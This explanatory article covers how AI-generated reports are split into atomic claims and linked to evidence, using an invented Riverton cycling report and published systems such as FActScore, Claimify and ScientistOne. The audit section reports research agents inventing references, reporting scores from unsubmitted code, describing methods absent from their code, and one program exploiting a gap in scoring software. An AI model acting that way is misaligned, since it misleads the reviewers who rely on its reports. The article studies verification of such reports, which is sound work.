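# Atomic claims linked to evidence in AI-generated reports

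## What does it mean to link every claim to evidence?

Claim-level evidence linking is a way of writing a report so that someone else can check it. The writer breaks the report into statements small enough to judge one at a time and links each one to its support, such as a passage in a document, a calculation, or an instrument reading. Scholars have long done part of this with footnotes. This matters more now that software writes long reports for people who did none of the work behind them.

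The software is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step and carries it out with tools. Companies market the report-writing kind as "deep research". *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) describes such an agent with only three tools, which let it search the web, open a page and end the work. A search returns titles, addresses and snippets. The agent opens pages, adds their text to a pool of evidence, and keeps searching until it stops to write its report from the pool. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised reports with citations, drawn from hundreds of online sources in 5 to 30 minutes.

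Other agents analyse data as well as read papers. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an agent of the same name that takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers, executes 42,000 lines of code and carries out 166 data analyses. Mitchener and colleagues assume that a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do one analysis, so the same reading and analysis would take a scientist about 700 hours, or four months of full-time work. A reader who repeated all of it would lose the time the agent had saved.

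Business reports raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Russo, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Carnot*, imagine an analyst who asks an AI system for the top complaints about a company's products and the attributes that drive bad reviews. The system replies in a polished paragraph that the complaints are minor and that three attributes explain most of the bad reviews. The analyst cannot see which documents the system retrieved, whether its filter for complaints dropped some of the data, or whether all three attributes appear in the data. To find out, the analyst has to read the system's trace, if there is one, and perhaps redo parts of the analysis by hand, which cancels the benefit of automating it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, ask more generally whether anyone can verify the claims an automated research agent produces, even though the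 agent may well finish its task.

### An invented example

The following report is invented, and so are the town and its figures.

> Riverton opened 12 km of protected cycle lanes in May 2025. Cycling injuries fell from 50 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, a drop of 20%. The bridge counter showed 1,300 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2025, against 1,000 a year before. The lanes therefore made cycling safer.

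A reader can check the first sentence by finding the length and the month in the council notice. The second is based on a calculation, (50 − 40) ÷ 50 = 0.20, using two numbers from the town's injury records. The third is based on two counter readings, one for the first Tuesday of June 2025 and one for the first Tuesday of June 2024.

The fourth sentence, that the lanes made cycling safer, has no notice, sum or counter to support it. It is inferred from the other three sentences, which give the proposed cause (the lanes), the effect (the drop in injuries) and the bridge count. The count addresses the possibility that injuries fell only because fewer people cycled.

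Combining the second and third sentences can even make the case look stronger than it does in the report. Riverton had 50 injuries for 1,000 counted riders in 2024 and 40 for 1,300 in 2025, so injuries per counted rider fell by 38%, while total injuries fell by 20%. But the 38% figure assumes that a count from one Tuesday on one bridge reflects a year of cycling across the town. The report's "therefore" depends on some assumption of this sort, which the report never states.

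### Claims and atomic claims

A claim is a statement in a report that can be true or false. "Build more lanes" is an instruction, so it is not a claim. An atomic claim is small enough for a checker to judge true or false as a whole. The third Riverton sentence is too big because it contains two counter readings, and one could be right while the other is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how small an atomic claim should be. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) define it as a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. In *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard. They draw on the philosopher Bertrand Russell's logical atomism to define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about an individual or about a relation between individuals. The claim should be impossible to divide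 further without losing meaning, keep enough of the original to avoid ambiguity, be worth verifying, and be possible to judge without the surrounding text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the definition has long been contentious.

Splitting a text into atomic claims is called decomposition, and a language model usually does it. A further step, decontextualisation, rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own. For example, a reader can't tell from "against 1,000 a year before" what was counted, where or when, so it has to become something like "The bridge counter in Riverton showed 1,000 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2024."

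### Evidence links and the three kinds of evidence

An evidence link is a recorded pointer from a claim to the passage, computation or observation meant to support it. It is more specific than a bibliography, which leaves the reader to guess which source supports which sentence. For example, *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training deep research agents, instructs its agent to wrap the exact words of a supported claim in a tag containing the identifier of a web page the agent has visited. If a claim needs two pages together, the tag contains both identifiers.

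A source passage is a stretch of text or a table cell in an existing document. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) catalogues systems that link to a whole document, a paragraph, a sentence or even individual words. A link to a 60-page council report and a link to one line of it may both be correct, but the reader has to search much more text to check the first.

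A computation is a calculation together with its inputs, and a reader can check it by rerunning it or inspecting the code. Each statement in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a notebook, which is a file that keeps code and its output together. With a notebook, a reader can trace a percentage to the lines of code that produced it.

An observation is a record of something that happened, such as a line in a program's log, an instrument reading, or an entry in an injury register. The reader may not be able to repeat the event, so they have to ask whether it was recorded correctly and whether anyone has altered the record since.

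One kind often depends on another. For example, Riverton's 20% is computed from observed counts, so checking it means checking the counts as well as the division.

The evidence a claim needs depends on the type of claim. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out these requirements for research papers. A claim about earlier work needs a publication that exists and that the paper describes correctly. A number needs a recorded output, such as an execution log, a measurement or a simulation result. A description of a method needs the code that implements it. A conclusion needs to be derived from other claims in the paper through reasoning that a reader can verify.

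### Support, inference and warrant

A link to a real page is worthless if the page doesn't support the claim. Evidence supports a claim if, read fairly, it is enough to establish it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) test for support by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s", where P is the evidence and s is the statement.

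Their main example concerns the Beatles guitarist George Harrison. The evidence is a paragraph that gives his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The paragraph does not give his age, but the statement passes because any reader can work it out from the two dates. A harder example is the statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes, based on running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films. The sum is right, but the reader must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and must assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. So whether evidence is "enough" depends partly on what the reader already knows.

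A statement can pass the test and still be false. If the Riverton council printed the wrong length in its notice, "12 km" would pass despite being wrong. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment, and Min and colleagues define support relative to a body of knowledge that the user has chosen to trust.

An inference is the step from one or more claims, the premises, to a further claim, the conclusion. A warrant is the general reason why the premises bear on the conclusion. In the Riverton case, the warrant would be roughly that when injuries fall after a town builds protected lanes, and cycling has not declined, the lanes are the likely cause. A reader can accept every premise and still reject the warrant, perhaps after learning that injuries fell just as much in neighbouring towns that built no protected lanes.

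A synthesis claim, such as "The lanes therefore made cycling safer", interprets or combines several findings, so it has no single source. An ordinary claim links to a document or record outside the report, whereas a synthesis claim links first to other claims in the same report. The reader has to judge both the claims and the inference that connects them.

### Judges and scores

Because a long report can contain hundreds of claims, researchers often use software to check them. A language model used as a judge is prompted to grade text against stated criteria, such as whether a passage supports a claim. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists known weaknesses of these judges, including a bias towards longer answers, sensitivity to the order in which answers appear, and a bias towards models similar to the judge.

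Researchers use three measures to score such software and the programs that split reports. Suppose human annotators find 16 atomic claims in a report, and a program lists 10, 8 of which match theirs.

- Precision is the share of the program's output that is correct, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of what the program should have found that it did find, here 8 out of 16, or 50%.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here about 62%, and stays low if either one is low.

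### The hope and the worry

Linking claims to evidence draws on three traditions. Factuality evaluation began as a way to measure how often language models write false statements. The score devised by Min and colleagues is the percentage of a text's atomic facts that a chosen source supports. Nanopublications come from scientific publishing, and each one contains a single machine-readable assertion with its provenance and publication details. Argument mapping shows in a diagram which claims support or oppose others. Some recent proposals draw on more than one of these traditions. For example, *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) puts layered claims, evidence links and explicit assumptions in a single diagram, and records which model version drafted each part and which person approved it.

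Linking every claim to evidence is meant to make checking fast. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main burden of a machine-written report is working out which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored and where the sources conflict. They call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. The reviewers may use the report, the sources it cites and a structured record that connects the two. If they have to rerun the experiments or piece the reasoning together from logs, the agent is not auditable. In a company, the links would partly serve to make responsibility clear. *ProvenanceTrace* (2026) proposes giving every claim a status, linked evidence and an owner, so that a manager can justify approving a report and an auditor can later see why. A Riverton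 councillor with such a report could open three links and confirm in a few minutes that the lanes, the injuries and the count are as described.

The councillor might then stop, but the council needs to know whether the lanes worked, and the report's answer depends on whether its fourth sentence follows from the first three. Methods built around separate claims can miss that inference by design. Zhang and colleagues require that a reader be able to judge each atomic claim without the surrounding claims, but a "therefore" has meaning only in relation to them. Their procedure also splits up only sentences that state facts, and sets aside those that merely connect parts of the text. Min and colleagues' score gives every fact equal weight, an assumption they state and one that suits the short biographies they tested it on. If each sentence of the Riverton report counts as one claim, the score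 would be 75% both for a version with a wrong lane length and a sound conclusion and for a version with three correct facts and a conclusion that does not follow.

Rasheed and colleagues would include the reasoning in the record too. Their scheme represents sources, reasoning steps and claims as points in one network, and labels each reasoning step as deduction, induction or synthesis. A reviewer of the Riverton report would then find an entry for the "therefore", but would still have to decide whether evidence from one bridge on one Tuesday justifies it.

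## How is a report split into claims?

Most splitting programs go through a report one sentence at a time. They give a language model the sentence, usually with some of the sentences around it, and the model returns a list of claims. The model has to pick out the statements that can be checked, work out what pronouns and vague dates refer to, split the statements into separate claims and remove duplicates. Some programs put all these steps in one prompt, and others use a separate prompt for each.

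### From sentences to claims

Zhang and colleagues decide what to check by sorting sentences into facts, opinions, instructions and others, such as rhetorical questions. In their 500 Chinese answers to open-ended questions, 2,484 of 2,907 sentences were facts. But a single sentence can mix fact and opinion. "Riverton's wonderful new lanes are 12 km long" gives a length that can be measured, but "wonderful" is an opinion. Claimify, a program presented in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), rewrites such sentences to keep only the checkable part. Even people find it hard to identify factual claims. Three annotators labelled whether sentences from answers by Microsoft's Copilot contained one. Their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and reached 0.72 only after they discussed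 their disagreements.

The next step is to resolve any ambiguity in the sentence. "They will update the policy next year" doesn't identify the people, the policy or the year. Grammar can also be ambiguous. A sentence saying that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Companies A and B could mean that it advanced both at each company, or one at each. Claimify checks whether a group of readers would probably agree on one reading, given the context. If they wouldn't, it discards the whole sentence, including any part that was clear. When it fills a gap from context, it usually puts the added words in square brackets so that readers can tell them from the report's own.

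The prompt for splitting text into claims is usually a short instruction followed by worked examples. The examples seem to matter more than the instruction. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024), two prompts with different instructions but the same examples split one test sentence identically. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that a template with six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) produces vague fragments when the original claim is short, while a list that can be any length does not.

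Duplicates matter because most scores count claims. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) give the example of a sentence saying that the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians, where he won two trophies. Their program may extract one fact per trophy and attach "played for Corinthians" to both. If he had never played there, a simple count would include two errors for one mistake, so they count the repeated part once.

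### FActScore and its successors

The usual starting point for this work is FActScore, the score that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted the atomic facts, human annotators corrected them, and other annotators compared each fact with Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The score for one text is

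FActScore = number of atomic facts that the source supports ÷ number of all atomic facts.

A system's score is its average over all the prompts it answers. ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

The formula gives every fact equal weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, and that the source never contradicts itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia roughly meet these assumptions, but a business report that draws on two conflicting databases does not. The formula also measures precision but not recall, so a text with three safe facts scores 100%, while one with 40 facts and one error scores 97.5%.

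Later systems mostly kept the split into claims but changed what the claims contain. According to Liu and colleagues, SAFE added a step that resolves pronouns and set a target number of facts so that very short texts score lower. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and keeps their times and places attached. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps FActScore's assumptions and its two steps, generating facts and then validating them.

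### The Riverton report at two grain sizes

The table shows the four sentences of the Riverton report split by hand, first into claims that keep their details together and then into the smallest pieces that are still claims.

| Sentence | Coarse claims | Fine claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Riverton opened 12 km of protected cycle lanes in May 2025. | Riverton opened something. It opened cycle lanes. The lanes are protected. They are 12 km long. The opening was in May. It was in 2025. |
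| 2 | Riverton had 50 cycling injuries in 2024. Riverton had 40 cycling injuries in 2025. Cycling injuries in Riverton fell by 20% from 2024 to 2025. | Riverton had cycling injuries in 2024. They numbered 50. Riverton had cycling injuries in 2025. They numbered 40. The number fell. The fall was 20%. |
| 3 | Riverton's bridge counter showed 1,300 cyclists on the first Tuesday of June 2025. It showed 1,000 on the first Tuesday of June 2024. | The bridge has a counter. The counter counts cyclists. It showed 1,300 on one day. That day was the first Tuesday of June 2025. It showed 1,000 on another day. That day was the first Tuesday of June 2024. |
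| 4 | The lanes that Riverton opened in May 2025 made cycling there safer. | Cycling became safer. The lanes caused the change. |

The coarse split has 7 claims and the fine one has 20. If the lanes are really 10 km long and everything else is right, the same error gives the report a score of 75% when each sentence counts as one claim, 86% with the coarse split and 95% with the fine one.

The fine split shows exactly where the error is, since only "They are 12 km long" fails. But many of its pieces, such as "They numbered 40", can't be checked without knowing what was counted, where and when. Decontextualisation, in which a program puts those details back, partly undoes the splitting. Here it produces "Riverton had 40 cycling injuries in 2025", which is the coarse claim again.

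The word "therefore" is missing from both columns.

### What counts as atomic

The definitions don't really provide a rule for when to stop splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example of a claim that California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban. It splits naturally into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They conclude that the search for atomicity "lacks a clear endpoint" and leave atomicity out of their tests. *CREDENCE* (2026) allows each claim at most one independently verifiable assertion, which leaves open what counts as one assertion. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, define the right size as whatever the checking program handles best, so a claim could be the right size for one checker and too big for another.

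Wanner and colleagues looked for a firmer rule in philosophy and linguistics. Like Zhang and colleagues, they started from Russell's minimal facts about individuals. Neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of sentence meaning, adds that an action counts as an individual too, so its time, its place and the person who did it each become a separate statement. Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, show how this works for "The juggler performs at a party":

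∃x₁ ∃e (Juggler(x₁) ∧ Perform(e) ∧ Agent(e, x₁) ∧ ∃x₂ (Party(x₂) ∧ At(e, x₂)))

In words, there is a juggler x₁, there is a performing event e, x₁ does e, there is a party x₂, and e happens at x₂. Each of these five parts can become a claim. The fine Riverton split follows roughly the same method. But a language model imitating this method sometimes produces nonsense. Srikanth and Rudinger discarded the claim "The thing being swept is up", which their model extracted from a sentence about a man who "sweeps up".

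Wanner and colleagues tested how much the choice of method matters by splitting the same 6,000 machine-written biographies into claims in several ways. Their own method produced an average of 43.5 claims per biography, compared with 20.2 and 32.9 for two earlier methods. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% depending on the method.

That range overstates the effect of grain size. The 24.1% came from a method based on a grammatical parser, which produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims were supported by the sentence they came from. Without that method, the range is 33.0% to 35.3%, and the coarsest and finest methods both average 33.0%. They agree partly because of averaging, since GPT-4's biographies scored 54.8% with the coarsest method and 51.1% with the finest. Still, unfaithful splitting seems to have distorted the score more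 than coarse splitting did.

Splitting a text into more claims does not guarantee a more complete list. In *FACTEHR*, Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024) had four language models split 2,168 clinical notes into facts using the same prompt. Some models produced 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as others, but higher counts did not bring better coverage of the notes.

### Too bare or too loaded

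*Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) argues against splitting text into fully atomic facts. In one example, a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986". If "She" is replaced only with "Ann Jansson", and another Ann Jansson won such a medal, a page about that other woman would seem to confirm the claim. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this confusion. Adding her birth date and club too would make the claim harder to check, because a page that confirms the medal might not mention them.

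"Molecular Facts" sets two requirements for rewriting a claim. Decontextuality means that the claim, read alone, has the meaning it had in the original text. Minimality means adding as little as possible to achieve this. The paper defines the minimal rewrite as the adequate one that the largest number of documents would fully support. "Rugby player" is therefore a better label for a man named Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents are likely to confirm it.

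To measure how often rewriting overloads a claim, Gunjal and Durrett used ChatGPT answers from an existing dataset of 812 claims. They looked for rewritten claims that added a second fact, such as a rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" that also calls the album a compilation. For each one, they generated an article that supported the original fact but left out the extra one, then ran an automatic checker. With a simple rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims changed from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with SAFE's more restrictive prompt. When the researchers read these cases, they judged 72.5% and 43.8% of them to be truly overloaded, or roughly 10% and 2% of all claims.

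The opposite fault, missing context, is harder to spot by eye. Metropolitansky and Larson give the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete, but in the source Smith was talking about electric vehicles on a podcast. A checker that found him opposing healthcare regulation could call the claim false, even though the source was right. Conversely, a claim that refers only to "the court" that halted the Florida recount, in the dispute that settled George W. Bush's presidency, looks incomplete but could only mean one court. So their software writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence for both versions, and compares the verdicts. Missing context counts against a claim mainly when adding it would change the verdict.

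Adding context can also introduce errors, since a model may add the wrong name or date. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) guards against this by storing each rewritten claim with a verbatim quotation from its source. The program drops any claim whose quotation it can't find in the source, and later checks whether the quotation supports the rewritten wording.

### What splitting loses or distorts

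The damage from careless splitting is easiest to see in sentences that do more than state a fact. Here are six invented examples that might appear in a longer Riverton report, each split this way.

| At risk | Sentence | Careless split |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The lanes may have prevented ten injuries. | The lanes prevented ten injuries. |
| Condition | If the council extends the lanes, injuries will fall further. | Injuries will fall further. |
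| Attributed opinion | The cycling club considers the bridge dangerous. | The bridge is dangerous. |
| Scope | Injuries fell on roads with protected lanes. | Injuries fell in Riverton. |
| Comparison | Injuries fell more in Riverton than in nearby towns. | Injuries fell in Riverton. |
| Cause | Injuries fell because the lanes keep cars away from cyclists. | Injuries fell. The lanes keep cars away from cyclists. |

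The first four splits produce claims that aren't in the report, so a checker may blame the report for the splitting program's error. The last two produce claims that are true whenever the original sentence is true, but they leave out its main point, which is the comparison or the cause. A checker could confirm every claim without checking that point.

In one clinical note that Munnangi and colleagues print, all four models left out the earlier X-ray that the doctor had compared with the new one. The paper's accuracy measure would not catch this kind of loss, because it counts the claim that there is fluid on the left side as fully supported by "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan", even though the claim omits the increase. Attribution is also hard to preserve when the grammar is ambiguous. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence in which John emphasised the support he had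 received, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". Either John or the writer could be making the point about mentorship, and splitting the sentence requires choosing one reading.

The nearest evidence on hedges comes from a different task, in which software compressed stored notes. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) reports that, in a set of 60 claims, statements of source and certainty survived 30.3% of the time when they had their own labelled fields and 14.4% of the time when they were part of the prose. The difference was almost the same in a second set of 60 claims. A single source field is also poorly suited to recording disagreement, for example when a sales team says that the Helsinki office owns a client relationship and the account plan lists Berlin.

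Relations between sentences are the most likely to be lost, because most programs split each sentence separately. *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2024) splits text into short question-and-answer pairs and acknowledges that its method, like earlier ones, misses errors in relations that are implicit or span sentences. *VeriFact* (2025) adds a check for lost relations. Its prompt gives a model a list of relation types (time, cause, condition, contrast and concession), with examples such as "If Congress agrees, the government will relinquish its stake".

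### Testing a splitter

A splitting program therefore has to pass at least two tests. The first is entailment, which means that each claim must follow from the original text. A claim that drops the word "may" from the original would fail. The second is coverage, which means that the claims together must capture everything checkable in the original, including any comparisons. *DecMetrics* (2025) automates a version of the coverage test by merging the claims and estimating the probability that the merged text supports the original.

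Wanner and colleagues combine the two in a score called DecompScore, the number of claims that the original sentences support, averaged over all texts. Their own method scored highest, at 42.3. But every additional supported claim raises the score, even if the claim is trivial.

Splitting can produce few errors on easy texts, which can make it look like a solved problem. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers on biographical, scientific and geographical topics. They found 1 claim that misstated the answer, 13 that could not stand alone and 3 that were missing from the list.

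Metropolitansky and Larson ran a larger and harder test. They compared Claimify with three other splitters on 396 Copilot answers covering many subjects, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to split the text and do most of the grading.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
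| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

Almost everything VeriScore extracted was faithful, but it missed nearly half of what a reader could have checked, so one test is not enough. DnD covered the most, but it also included about four-fifths of the uncheckable elements, while Claimify excluded 89% of them. Claimify has the best balance, though it still misses about one in eight checkable elements.

Claimify had a small advantage on context. About 80.5% of its claims passed the test that compared verdicts with and without added context, versus 78% to 79% for the other methods. With Google as the search engine, the added context changed the verdict on 11.5% of Claimify's claims. Some other claims failed because searching without the added context turned up the wrong evidence. For instance, a checker given "Miller has been described as an architect" could find evidence about a man who designs buildings, when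 the source was about Stephen Miller and immigration policy.

### Qualifiers attached to facts

Liu and colleagues try to avoid the choice between bare and loaded claims by changing the format. Their program, TriQua, stores a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, is located in, Europe). For a more complex fact, it adds labelled qualifiers to the triple. If the statement is that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments, the triple contains the population, and two qualifiers contain the year and the exclusion.

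The checker gets the triple and its qualifiers together, so it can identify which population to look up, but it marks the triple and each qualifier as separate units. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three, instead of the zero it would get if it were treated as one claim.

On 157 biographies, the resulting scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the language model, and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average. A rival method that uses plain triples correlated about as well but had larger errors. Qualifiers helped more clearly on a second set of texts with more abstract subjects, where one of two AI judges found that 98.5% of TriQua's facts followed from the source, against 92.9% for plain triples. More of VeriScore's sentences could stand alone, at 98.0% against 95.4% for TriQua. The judges found misused qualifiers in 1%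 to 2% of cases, but they agreed only moderately about which ones, so the exact rate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues did not test coverage.

TriQua's qualifiers can record causes and sources as well as times and places, but a qualifier may modify only the triple, not another qualifier. This makes layered statements awkward to represent. In "The club says the lanes may have helped, but only in summer", for example, the hedge and the season both belong to what the club says. Qualifiers that wrongly modified other qualifiers were more common in the more abstract texts.

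### Trained decomposers

The methods so far mostly rely on instructions to a general-purpose model. Training a model can help a great deal, even with little data. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on 350 of their annotated answers. With only three examples in the prompt, the model's F1 against the human claims was 44%, counting close paraphrases as matches. Training raised it to 66%. When only exact wording counted, F1 rose from 21% to 41%.

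Magomere and colleagues trained a model of the same size to reason in four steps. It finds the checkable part of a sentence, makes it self-contained, lists the relations that the meaning depends on (including attribution, cause, comparison and negation), and then splits it into claims that keep those relations. The model first imitated about 13,700 examples from a model fifty times larger. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct formatting, for claims that led a checking program to the right verdict, and for satisfying a checklist that covered missing qualifiers and invented additions. When the researchers left out both the checklist and the imitation stage, the model drifted towards coarse claims, averaging 1.5 per input on one test set, compared with 2.4 after the full training.

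The trained model produced 8.14 claims per input on average, while FActScore's prompt produced 22.92. Three of the researchers rated claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. The trained model did better than the larger model on most of the five criteria. FActScore's claims were about as complete, but they scored close to zero for uniqueness because they overlapped heavily and included trivia such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date". A later section covers whether better splitting also leads to better verdicts.

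This model still works sentence by sentence, with two sentences of context on either side. When it splits Riverton's fourth sentence, its input would include the injury figures and the bridge counts, but not the first sentence, which identifies the lanes. It could preserve the claim that the lanes made cycling safer, but the link between that claim and the three sentences before it spans several sentences, and Magomere and colleagues say their method may miss such relations.

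## How is a claim tied to its evidence?

A program can link a claim to its evidence while writing the claim or afterwards. When an agent writes "40 cycling injuries in 2025" in the Riverton report, it could record which line of the injury register the number came from. Alternatively, a separate program could search for a passage that supports the finished sentence. A link found afterwards shows that the claim has support but not where the claim came from, because the agent may have written the sentence from memory.

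### Recording links while writing

ScientistOne, the Google system that Meng and colleagues built, records the links between claims and evidence as it writes. It carries out a whole research project by itself, including reading the literature, writing and testing code, and producing a paper. It follows a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must trace back through a recorded chain to a source. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's announcement of the system, divides the standard into completeness, which means that every claim has a chain, and correctness, which means that the chain supports the claim. A program can test completeness by looking for missing links, but correctness requires a different test for each type of claim.

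| Claim type | Example | Evidence the standard requires | Final check in ScientistOne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | "Smith et al. showed X" | A real publication, correctly described | The reference is in the bibliography, and a language model judges whether its abstract supports the claim |
| Numerical | The method scores 87.3% | A recorded output | The number matches the cited log line or one up to three lines away |
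| Methodological | The method uses a three-layer neural network | The code that implements it | The wording overlaps with the experiment log |
| Conclusion | The method beats an earlier one by 5% | Other claims and verifiable reasoning | No check of its own |

Some of these checks fall short of the standard. The citation check uses only abstracts, although the system reads up to 100 papers in full for each topic. The method check compares the paper with a log of the experiments, but the standard requires comparing it with the code itself.

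The writing starts only after the system has gathered its reading notes, code, scores and logs. It then has six steps:

1. A language model drafts an outline of the paper and tags every factual claim with the log line, score file, reference or experiment behind it.
2. Ordinary code checks the tags. Every tagged item must exist, and the main score must match the score of the best run. Each claim gets a label: supported, partly supported or unsupported.
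3. A language model acts as a critic and looks for faults that such code can't find, including contradictions, missing comparisons and conclusions that are too strong for the evidence.
4. A language model rewrites the outline to fix both sets of problems, and drops or softens unsupported claims. Steps 2 to 4 run at most twice, and the system abandons the paper if too few claims have support.
5. The system composes the paper from the checked outline, one section at a time.
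6. A claim verifier compares each claim in the draft with its declared source, because paraphrasing and rounding can introduce new errors. A language model then rewrites or removes the sentences that fail.

The system writes prose from a list of numbers and comparisons that have already passed a check, so it doesn't have to find support for a sentence after writing it. But the tags in step 1 are still a language model's own statement of what each claim rests on. The later steps test whether the tagged source fits the claim, but they cannot show that the model drew the claim from that source.

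ScientistOne's links help it control its own quality, but it strips all the tags from the paper at the end. Readers get ordinary prose and references, and would need the system's internal files to trace a number to its log line. A Kosmos report, by contrast, keeps a citation for each statement.

### The audit of 75 papers

Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other research agents on five problems in computer systems, such as making data transfers between clouds cheaper. All the agents used the same language model, and each wrote three papers per problem, for a total of 75. To audit the papers, the researchers reran the code to check the main score, looked up every reference in scholarly databases, and had language models compare the method section with the code.

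| System | Scores that a rerun confirmed | Invented references | Methods that match the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |

The scores are out of 12 because one problem's score depends on hardware speed, so a rerun on another machine would not match.

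DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory and invented 21% and 9% of them, respectively. ScientistOne and AI Scientist-v2 took theirs from database searches and invented none. According to the paper's abstract, ScientistOne is the only system with no invented references, but the paper's table also shows none for AI Scientist-v2. AI Scientist-v2 has nothing like ScientistOne's tagging, so looking references up before writing seems to be enough to prevent invented references.

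A reported number can come from a real experiment and still not match the submitted code. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted code scored 22.79. The higher score came from a different version of the code, which the agent had run in a side experiment. The model that wrote the paper saw summaries from every stage and picked the better score. Linking the reported score to the submitted code's own run would have exposed the mismatch.

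AutoResearchClaw writes its code and its paper in separate stages, and the writing stage gets no information about how the code works. One of its papers describes a system called STAR that has a fast method for detecting conflicts between database transactions, but the code contains no such method. The paper's score was within 3% of the rerun's score, so a reader who checked only the score would not have discovered that the method was missing.

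ScientistOne's one mismatch was of the same kind. Its paper describes a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code is a fixed routing procedure that never calls a language model. Meng and Pfister use the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems got wrong.

The audit's results call for caution, partly because the same team built ScientistOne and the audit, and also adapted the four rivals to problems they were not designed for. AI Scientist-v2 suited the problems so badly that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its method score with the others. People confirmed the invented references and failed scores by hand, but nobody estimated how many failures the audit missed. It missed at least one in ScientistOne's favour. On a problem about arranging tables, a ScientistOne program raised its score by exploiting a gap in the scoring software, but only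 one of five language-model judges flagged it, so the audit counted the paper as clean.

The audit also checks only that a reference exists, not that it supports the claim. Conclusion claims get no check. An automated reviewer rejected 9 of the 15 ScientistOne papers. Meng and colleagues attribute the rejections partly to phrases such as "near-optimal", which the claim verifier does not reliably catch.

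They also report that 627 of the 639 numbers in ScientistOne's papers could be traced to a log line. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as when the program mistook the "80GB" in a processor's name for a result. But the system uses this same check to correct its drafts, so a high pass rate is not surprising.

Meng and Pfister conclude that agents should build evidence chains as they make claims instead of reconstructing them later. The audit is consistent with this, but it compares whole systems that differ in many other ways, so it can't isolate the effect of timing.

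### Searching for links afterwards

When a text has no links to its evidence, readers have to search for that evidence themselves. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use a language model to extract officers' names from police records on the use of force. The project covers over 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. When the model returns a name from a 35-page file, a journalist has to find the place in the file that supports it.

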